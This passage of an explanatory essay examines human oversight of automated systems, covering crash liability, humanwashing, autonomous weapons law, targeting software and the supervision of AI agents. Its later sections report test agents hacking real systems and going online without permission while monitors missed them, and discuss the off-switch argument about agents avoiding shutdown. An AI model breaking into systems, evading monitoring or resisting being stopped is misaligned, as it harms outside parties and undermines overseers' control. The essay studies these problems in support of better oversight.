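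They would like the law to encourage involved interaction, because each question reveals something about what the program is doing. But counting questions can mislead too. A route planner could have the driver answer twenty yes-or-no questions, or it could list every combination of answers and let the driver choose. The computation is nearly the same, but nobody can choose sensibly from a list of more than a million routes. An office could also make the caseworker answer ten questions about every flag and then ignore her answers. By definition, none of those ten questions would be a real query, but an outsider would have to analyse the program to prove it.

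### Five types of failure and the Uber crash

Chiodo and colleagues therefore add five types of failure:

- The machine fails, for example when it meets an input that nobody planned for.
- The workflow fails, as when the person has too little time or power.
- The interface between them fails, perhaps because the output is incomplete or the person has had too little training.
- The person fails through tiredness, bias or lack of courage.
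- Outside circumstances, such as bad laws or pressure from the workplace, defeat the arrangement.

The list came partly from one author's consultations with more than 25 AI start-ups between 2020 and 2022. Before anything had gone wrong, developers told the author several times that a problem would be "human error" by an operator and therefore not their company's responsibility.

All five types appear in Chiodo and colleagues' account of the first known pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. They take the details from the 2019 report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator.

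The car had a human on the loop, a driver whose job was to keep her hands over the wheel and her foot above the brake without touching either, because a touch would switch the automation off. She had been doing this for 19 minutes. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but Uber had not programmed the software to recognise someone crossing outside a marked crossing. For about four seconds, it classified the pedestrian first as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, then as "other". It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact and first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before, which is about as fast as a person can react. Elish adds that the car, a modified Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, which could probably have stopped the car in time, but Uber's self-driving mode disabled that system.

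The driver had been looking down for the last six seconds before the crash, allegedly at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. An attentive driver might well have braked within five seconds, so she was partly to blame. But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly, and had turned off the automatic braking that could have compensated for her lapse.

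Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and received three years' probation. Uber settled privately with members of the victim's family within weeks of the crash, so Chiodo and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they write that civil liability also fell on the driver and that the law did not hold the company accountable in any way. However, a private settlement involves no public finding of fault, and only the driver has been convicted.

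### Explaining a decision or assigning blame for it

The Uber driver's contribution was easy to identify, because all she could do was take over or not. Chiodo and colleagues argue that there is an unavoidable trade-off between explainability and responsibility. If a person acts only once, an investigator can see what she did but learns little about how the software reached its output. The investigator can learn more if she gives input throughout the process, but then it is harder to tell which step caused the harm.

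Suppose the caseworker has to answer two questions in the fraud system. The first is whether the cleaner received two wages in April, and she answers yes. The second is whether he declared both as April income, and she answers no, because he had correctly declared one under March. The system suspends his payment. Anyone who reads this exchange can see how the mistake happened, but both answers were true, so the fault might lie with the second question, with the rule that combined the answers, or with the caseworker for not asking why he had declared only one for April.

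The trade-off is plausible in a case like this, but Chiodo and colleagues argue for it and do not prove it formally. Their definitions contain no measure of explainability or responsibility. Investigators could also rerun the program with one answer changed, and this would often show which answer mattered. Making blame easier to assign also does not make it fairer. A single click makes the caseworker easy to find, which is partly why she is likely to become a moral crumple zone.

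They suggest that courts borrow from British asbestos cases when nobody can trace a harm to one step. In those cases, workers developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos, and nobody could tell which exposure had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. Within months, Parliament let mesothelioma victims claim the full sum from any one of the employers. Parliament's rule seems better for someone like the cleaner, who would not have to work out how much the software and the caseworker had each contributed. The proportional rule would also be hard to apply, because there is no measure for the influence of a question or an answer as there is for the length and intensity of asbestos exposure.

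### How a jury divided the blame for a Tesla crash

Juries sometimes divide fault between a person and a system's maker without any such unit. In April 2019, a man was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

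In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found the driver 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that the driver was not a defendant because he had already settled with the victims. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the jury decided that Tesla's design and rollout of Autopilot had helped enable the driver's inattention. The verdict required Tesla to pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, which made up about 82 percent of the total.

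The outcome also depended on who was hurt. Marquette Law School points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes kill the Tesla's own driver. With the same division of fault, a driver who sued Tesla would have collected nothing in most states, because they bar claims by people who bear most of the blame. Marquette's earlier article *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking and the jury put no blame on Tesla.

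After the verdict, Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule in its favour, order a new trial or change the judgment. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. A manufacturers' association supports the company, arguing that carmakers should not be punished for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*, 2026). The victims' side answered in September that the jury had heard enough to conclude that the driver was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict and blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

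Drivers who have little to do are likely to look away, so a company that gives them the task of supervising should expect it, though the manufacturers have a point that no design can stop every driver from doing something stupid. What the company tells drivers also matters. Elish quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying of its new steering software in 2015, "It's almost to the point where you can take your hands off". He added that drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel.

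### Liability that follows control

Most claims for compensation require the victim to show that somebody was at fault. Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta proposes a way to apply this rule when a person signs a decision made by a machine. Her article compares Spain and France, and Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) reproduces its abstract. She asks whether the operator could really control the process, and whether the operator used that ability. To have control, the operator needs the relevant information, an understanding of the system, a real chance to contradict it and the power to intervene. These conditions resemble Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, but omit good intentions.

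To get compensation under this proposal, the cleaner would have to show both that the oversight was bad and that it caused his loss, although courts can sometimes compensate people for a lost chance. If a proper review would have had a 40 percent chance of catching the error, a court might award him 40 percent of what he lost. The caseworker's lack of control would not automatically make the provider or the agency liable. A court would have to find out who had controlled the conditions that mattered. It could use Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act to judge how careful each party should have been, but a breach of those articles would not by itself create liability.

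This is fairer to the caseworker than a rule that holds her alone responsible because she signed, but it is demanding for the cleaner, who would need records from both the agency and the provider to show who controlled what.

In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider would instead shift liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it, such as the people who select the data and design, train and test the system. Tschider argues that American law now protects developers too well, partly because their contracts limit what they pay and partly because faults are hard to trace to their source. Developers can fix a fault for everyone, and liability gives them a reason to do so. But if the developer always paid, an agency would have less reason to give its caseworkers enough time.

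The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes some way in this direction. It applies from 9 December 2026 to products that reach the market after that date, covers software, including AI, and does not require proof of fault. The victim must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but courts can presume either of these if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after the sale when judging whether it is defective, so the manufacturer in Matthias's example could not avoid liability just by arguing that the lift had learned the behaviour itself.

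Under the directive, a third party's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a defect and an inattentive operator together injured a pedestrian, she could claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which could then try to recover part of it from others. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. It would therefore not cover the cleaner's missing benefits, or a loan or job that someone was wrongly refused. For these harms, people still depend mainly on data protection law, discrimination law and ordinary claims based on fault.

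### Humanwashing

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims for harm caused by AI easier to prove, but announced its withdrawal in 2025. Citizens' groups had already complained that the draft protected commercial secrets and still left victims with a heavy burden of proof. Wilson and colleagues point out that the draft also excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies an incentive to describe their systems as having a human in the loop and say no more about it. Article 22 of the GDPR creates a similar incentive because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

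Humanwashing is the use of a nominal human to make a system look safe and accountable. The word "loop" may help create this impression because it has two meanings. In engineering, a control loop carries information from a machine to a controller and instructions back. In everyday speech, someone "in the loop" is only kept informed. A company can say an employee is "in the loop" because she receives a copy of each decision, and let customers assume she can change it.

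Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human reviewer has on decisions and what evidence there is of it. If no effect is evident, they consider the claim of human oversight probable humanwashing. They do not count how many companies do this, but they propose surveys and workplace observation to find out what such reviewers do. The cleaner's lawyer could likewise ask the benefits office how many flags the caseworker rejected last year and how many of those payments then went out.

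A reviewer with no real power over decisions can still help a company by making its system look safe before an accident and by giving the victim someone else to blame afterwards. Silva Urdaneta's approach would make it harder to shift blame this way. If the company's own records showed that the reviewer could not have changed the decision, the court would have to determine who could have changed it.

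## Human control of weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once a person has activated it. The person who launches it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Many military drones are not autonomous in this sense, because a distant operator picks the target. Some autonomous weapons contain no AI.

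*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) lists the main objections to autonomous weapons. Robots may be unable to make the distinctions the law of war requires, such as telling a fighter from a civilian. It may be wrong in principle for any machine to decide whether a person lives. And if the weapon kills the wrong people, there may be nobody to hold responsible, as Sparrow argued.

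### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The British disarmament group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It wanted people to stay in control of decisions to use lethal force, and therefore to be morally responsible for them. Many scholars and diplomats adopted the phrase. "Control" sounded more exact than having a person "in the loop", and "meaningful" ruled out a soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. But nobody had defined the phrase in enough detail for an engineer to design a system that met it.

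Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven looked for a definition of human control in the philosophy of free will. According to Fischer and Ravizza, people are responsible for an action if the way they decided on it meets two conditions: it responds to reasons, and it is their own. A man whose agoraphobia keeps him indoors while somebody outside needs help fails the first condition, because he sees the reason to go out but cannot act on it. A brainwashed person fails the second, because the way they decide is not their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon and the people around it as a single decision-making mechanism, and adapt the two conditions to it.

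**Tracking** requires the whole mechanism to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts on which those reasons depend. This means that the weapon must also be able to act differently if those facts are different. For example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It gave good results, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a weapon that recognised enemy trucks by the road they used could have an equally good record, but it would mistake a school bus on that road for an enemy truck.

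**Tracing** requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. Suppose the programmers know that a weapon mistakes farm tools for rifles, but think the army is responsible for dealing with it. The commander accepts responsibility for every strike, but believes the weapon never errs. The weapon fails the condition because no one person meets both requirements.

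A weapon can meet both conditions and still serve a bad purpose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider an indiscriminate weapon to be under meaningful human control if a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack, and they consider the commander culpable. They leave open whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them, and they accept that people who share their definition may disagree about a particular weapon. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tries to make the account easier for designers to apply, but the account remains closer to a set of questions than to a legal test.

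### A weapon that chooses and software that recommends

Scholars disagree about whether a person must approve each attack. Asaro and others say a person must approve it shortly before it happens. Roorda thinks it is enough for commanders to follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, when they decide to deploy the weapon.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance and in advance, but doubt that commanders are ready to. They cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who listed what a general would have to consider first, including the weapon's accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could take it over.

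In an invented example, a drone circles over a desert for two hours and dives on any radar whose signal matches the enemy's air defences. Nobody approves the strike. The commander wants the radars destroyed but would hold fire if a family were sheltering beside one. The drone cannot detect a family, so by itself it fails the tracking condition. It passes if she has made sure that nobody lives in the area, because it will then do what she wants in nearly every situation it is likely to meet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this kind of solution, and suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists. If the commander also knows what the drone cannot detect, and that she will have to answer for the result, it passes the tracing condition too. The same drone would fail tracking over a city.

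In the second example, software analyses phone records and gives an officer a list of probable fighters. An aircraft attacks only the people he approves. One man is on the list because he bought a second-hand phone from a fighter. If the officer has an hour, video of the house and a colleague who knows the neighbourhood, he may find this out and make up for what the software missed. If he has only twenty seconds and a name, he will approve the strike whether or not the man is a fighter. The arrangement then fails the tracking condition. It probably also fails the tracing condition if the officer doesn't know that the software doesn't distinguish phones from their owners, and the developer, who does know, assumes that the officer checks.

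So the desert drone can be under meaningful human control even though nobody approves its attacks, while the list may not be, even though an officer approves every attack. As with Baum and Laux's approvers and monitors, a person's place in the process does not determine how much control that person has.

### The American standard

The United States prefers to speak of judgment. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording dates from 2012 and has been central to the American position at the UN, according to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. The Arms Control Association notes that the 2023 text again does not explain the phrase. American diplomats have defended the phrase's flexibility, arguing that the right amount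 of judgment differs between weapons. They have a point, since a ship's crew under missile attack has no time to approve each interception.

Most of the directive is about procedure. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. Among other things, they verify that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, and that if it cannot, it will break off or ask for instructions. The directive exempts some weapons from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, adds that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones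 abroad.

The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if software finds, tracks and ranks possible targets but an operator decides which of them to attack. Such weapons need no senior review. The desert drone would therefore need two rounds of approval, while the list of suspects would need none. Software that only produces a list might not count as part of a weapon system, and the directive would then not apply to it.

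Under the directive, semi-autonomous weapons must still allow "appropriate" human judgment, and their screens must help operators make informed decisions. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision, but one could argue that giving an operator a name and twenty seconds falls short of these requirements.

### What the Red Cross committee would forbid

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, published its own proposal in May 2021. It said that unpredictable autonomous weapons "should be expressly ruled out", and that states should also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. For the rest it proposed limits:

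- on targets, for example only "objects that are military objectives by nature", such as tanks
- on how long, how widely and on what scale a weapon operates
- on the situation, for example only where no civilians are present
- on supervision, so that a person can intervene and switch the weapon off in time

Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) that the committee still held this position in November 2026.

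The committee and the American directive differ most clearly on a drone that hunts soldiers by itself. The committee would forbid it whatever the safeguards, while the directive permits it if the officials approve. The directive could also permit an autonomous anti-tank weapon in an inhabited town, provided its use complied with the law of war, whereas the committee's suggested limits would keep it away from civilians. But the directive is sometimes stricter. It forbids the military to field the desert drone without senior approval, while the committee's rules would allow the drone if somebody supervised it.

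Outsiders can check the committee's limits more easily, because they can see whether a weapon attacked a person but not whether three officials weighed the risks well. The limits would also bind states by treaty, whereas the American government can rewrite its directive. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive makes it easier for the United States to keep developing and buying autonomous weapons. However, the committee's limits on autonomous weapons do not cover the list of suspects either, because an officer chooses whom to attack.

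### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American standard may already be changing. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department, now also called the Department of War, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The update is meant to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". A weapon could fully respect the chain of command and still leave its commander little to judge, so it matters a great deal whether the update keeps the directive's existing phrase about human judgment.

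The memorandum followed a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, arguing that today's AI was not reliable enough for such weapons. The department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose and declared the company a supply-chain risk. A US appeals court has upheld this blacklisting, according to a headline accompanying C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

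The department said that it did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, so the dispute was largely about who sets the limit. The department can reasonably argue that elected governments, not their suppliers, should make military policy. But a developer often knows best where its model fails, and tracing depends on that knowledge reaching someone who will answer for the model's use. The memorandum leaves developers less room to insist on limits. It orders agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to restrict how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

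Anthropic's refusal did not extend to weapons that keep a person in the decision. Software that recommends targets could satisfy both sides.

### Approving a target in twenty seconds

The best-known allegations about such software concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender, which had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. In the first weeks of the war, they said, the army largely relied on its output, although a check of a sample had found it wrong in about 10 percent of cases. One officer said he spent twenty seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". This review often consisted of making sure the target was a man. An earlier report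 described another system, the Gospel, which recommended buildings as targets.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and its information systems as "merely tools for analysts". It said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that attacking it was lawful.

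In both accounts an analyst looked at the software's output, but the accounts differ on what the analyst did next. Six people's statements cannot establish how a whole army worked, and a rule requiring independent examination does not prove that any took place. The British recruiters, for example, never read low-scoring applications. Logs of the analysts' reviews would be better evidence than either account.

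If the officers' account is right, the review could hardly have worked. With a 10 percent error rate, 3,700 of the 37,000 people listed would have been wrongly marked. Checking that a target is male would have removed any women among them, but none of the men. An officer would have approved a male civilian as readily as a fighter, so the process would fail the tracking condition.

Lack of time is only a partial excuse. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at twenty seconds each. At an hour each, 46 officers working eight-hour days could check them all in about a hundred days, and 46 is a small number for an army at war. As at Cigna, the length of the review depends partly on how many reviewers the organisation assigns. Some targets appear only briefly, and an officer who takes an hour may lose one, which is a reason to check the names in advance and use the last few seconds to see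 who else is in the house.

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily, makes short reviews even riskier. But targeting software can also help an officer, for example by flagging that a building on the target list is a school.

### Whether machines might obey the law better

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in a 2009 book that robots might obey the law of war better than soldiers do. He reasoned that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until the target is confirmed, even if it is destroyed while waiting. It does not panic or take revenge, and it could record violations by the soldiers beside it. Arkin was comparing robots with real soldiers, who often behave badly. In a US Army survey in Iraq, about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians.

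Critics such as Asaro and Noel Sharkey reply that the law requires judgements machines cannot make. A weapon must tell fighters from civilians, including civilians who only appear to have joined the fighting. Attackers must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect, and no sensor measures either the harm or the advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven found this argument persuasive for the robots of 2018, but it depends on what machines can do, so better machines could weaken it.

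A more lasting problem is that a weapon that reliably acts on its commander's reasons will also act on bad ones, whereas a soldier can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. As with benefits software, a single fault can also do harm on a large scale, because every copy of the weapon shares it.

Armies could also get some of the benefits Arkin describes without letting a machine choose whom to kill, by giving software the power to block a strike but not to start one. If the software mistook a barracks for a hospital, a legitimate target would escape and soldiers might die later as a result, but the software would not have chosen anyone to attack.

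### The talks at the UN

States have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding.

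Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating binding rules. About 100 states supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Ukraine, which is fighting a war largely with drones, backed or was open to a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, and the last session ran past 4 a.m. on 21 November.

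The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement", though the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Human Rights Watch called the decision "pushing the can down the road". The new mandate goes further than the earlier discussions because states have now agreed to draft an instrument, but the states that opposed binding rules can still block them in 2028.

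On 30 September the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous systems across the US military, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials say states should be ready to consider a process outside the convention. Governments banned anti-personnel mines that way in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, so such a process would have many participants. But the United States, Russia and Israel never joined the mine or cluster munitions treaties, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would bind them only if they joined.

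## Overseeing and stopping AI agents

The caseworker, the radiologist and the targeting officer each judged one output at a time. An AI agent carries out many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a code editor. Suppose the benefits office replaces its fraud score with an agent. To check the cleaner's claim, the agent opens his file, requests his tax record, writes to his employer and updates his income in the database, wrongly entering his double wage as extra income. It then drafts a letter and suspends his payment. Both actions follow logically from the wrong entry, so when the caseworker sees the suspension, the file supports it.

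Small risks also add up over a long task. If each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing harm, independently of the others, a task of ten steps does harm about 1 percent of the time and a task of 1,000 steps about 63 percent of the time. Steps that are harmless alone can also do harm in combination. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a claimant's medical file and to write to his employer, but it should not include information from the file in what it writes.

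### What the person sees, and when

The office could place the caseworker at any of four points in the agent's work.

| Arrangement | What she sees | Harm already done when she acts |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each step | One command at a time, before it runs | None, unless she approved a harmful step earlier |
| Approving only risky steps | The steps that a rule or a checking program picks out | Whatever the rule or program wrongly let through |
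| Watching and interrupting | A running record of the agent's actions | Everything up to the moment she stops it |
| Reviewing afterwards | The finished work, and the logs if the office kept them | All of it |

A person who approves each of an agent's steps has the best chance of preventing harm but sees the least context. For example, a caseworker asked to approve a change to a cleaner's recorded income for April may not see the payslip that would show the change is wrong. A colleague who reviews the case at the end of the week can see everything that happened, but by then the cleaner's employer has received a letter suggesting that the cleaner is dishonest.

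Interrupting takes time too. If the agent takes a step every two seconds and the caseworker needs 30 seconds to realise that one was wrong, she stops it 15 steps late. This matters little if she can reverse those steps. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude classify about a million actions by agents built on its Claude models. Claude classed only 0.8 percent of them, such as emailing a customer, as irreversible, but it could not always distinguish real actions from tests.

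### How many people it would take

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. If each agent asked for one approval an hour and each approval took a minute, the requests would keep 500 people constantly busy. If the agents ran day and night, the company would need about 2,100 people working 40 hours a week.

One request an hour is a low estimate. If each agent took 100 steps an hour and a person spent a minute approving each one, the work would require 50,000 people, more than one for each agent. If people approved only the irreversible steps, at Anthropic's rate of 0.8 percent, it would require 400. But a minute is very little time to understand a step in a task that has been running for hours, and at ten minutes per step the work would require 4,000 people.

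Reviewing agents' actions afterwards still takes a lot of people's time. The Record reported that when agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, its security team had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. At a minute each, one person would need about 40 seven-hour days to read them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a similar problem in ordinary work, where people's capacity to review code has become the constraint as Claude produces more of Anthropic's code.

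### What people approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked users by default to approve commands before it ran them. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Because most commands are harmless, this figure does not show whether users are paying attention. The 95 percent of VioGén's scores that Spanish police officers kept likewise does not show whether the officers were paying attention.

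Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request contained a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, stopped it. Testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

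The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so a programmer protecting her own company's database may well do better. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that approvals work badly, since it was about to stop asking for most of them. But the testers' stakes were the same throughout the session, so low stakes can't easily explain the fall from 17 to 5 percent. Repetition seems a much more likely cause.

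Many users had already stopped approving each step. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests, and by June 2026 almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval.

Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39 percent of those Claude Code presented before starting work. Some users probably preferred another design, so this does not prove that people spot more dangers in plans. But a plan shows how the steps fit together. A caseworker who read "update income, write to employer, suspend payment" could insist that the agent look at the March payslip first, which might never occur to her while approving the three commands separately.

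### Watching and interrupting

In the February study, Anthropic looked at how Claude Code users' habits changed with experience. Newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while those who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversaw the agent but had moved from approving its actions to monitoring them.

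This is plausible, but people who no longer approve commands can only change something by interrupting, so more interruptions do not necessarily mean closer attention. The reasons for interrupting were also mostly about getting the work done. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). Danger was not among the five most common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented harm.

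People were also less involved in harder tasks. Among customers' agents, 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67 percent on complex ones.

Anthropic argues from these findings that the law should not require people to approve every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants rules to focus on whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene effectively. The company sells agents and would bear the cost of a stricter rule, but its testers' results support its case against requiring approval for every action. Its case for relying on monitoring needs evidence that people who monitor agents stop harmful actions in time, which interruption rates do not provide.

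### How late people learned of the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. The attack took place on 11–13 July, although *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) dates the recorded activity from 9 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that same day to ask whether it was affected. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. It said so publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

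Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, but that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. About a month before that, an internal team had seen agents going online without permission. OpenAI accepted that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

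Some people did notice, and the staff on call seem to have had the authority to stop the test, but they misjudged what they saw. Their mistake is easier to understand because a log of agents practising attacks presumably contains many alarming entries, and the staff had to pick out the ones that were not part of the exercise.

In another case, an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government portal on 18 June, and the company didn't learn of it until August, at least six weeks later. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests.

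In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, after another incident during training, it said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

An on-call employee may be able to stop one test, but halting the training of a company's best models loses weeks of work and delays products, so the leadership has to decide. A pause can stop even misbehaviour that nobody has spotted yet, but it cannot undo a break-in. The company also decides when to restart its models, even though it loses money while they are idle.

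### Why an agent might let itself be switched off

A pause works only if the agents stop when people tell them to. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an agent pursuing a fixed goal may have a reason to avoid being stopped, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the model, the machine's only aim is to do what is good for a person, but it is unsure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to her, U, may be positive or negative. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the machine off.

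If the machine does not ask, the best it can expect is the average value of acting, E[U], or zero if that average is negative. If it asks and she judges well, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The machine then gets the larger of U and zero in every case, and on average this is never worse:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose an action's value, U, is +10 with a probability of 0.6 and −10 with a probability of 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring to someone who always judges correctly has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad.

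If she makes the wrong choice with probability q, whichever kind of action it is, deferring is worth 6 − 10q. Deferring is no longer better than acting once q reaches 0.4, which is also how often the machine would be wrong if it simply acted. With these payoffs, then, deferring is better only if she makes fewer mistakes than the machine would.

A person may be better at stopping bad actions than at allowing good ones, or the reverse. As with the caseworker's overrides, deferring to her then helps only if she stops more bad actions than good ones. Someone who stops few bad actions but never stops a good one is still worth asking, as long as asking has no drawbacks of its own.

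Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine should not always defer to people. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also warn designers that a machine too confident in its own estimates will be hard to correct, while one with too little confidence will be ineffective.

### Objections to the off-switch argument

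The gain from deferring shrinks as the machine improves. If the action is good 99 percent of the time, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 9.9. The delay in waiting for one of 500 busy reviewers could easily outweigh that difference of 0.1. The guarantee that the machine never loses by asking holds only if asking takes no time or effort, which isn't true in an office with thousands of agents.

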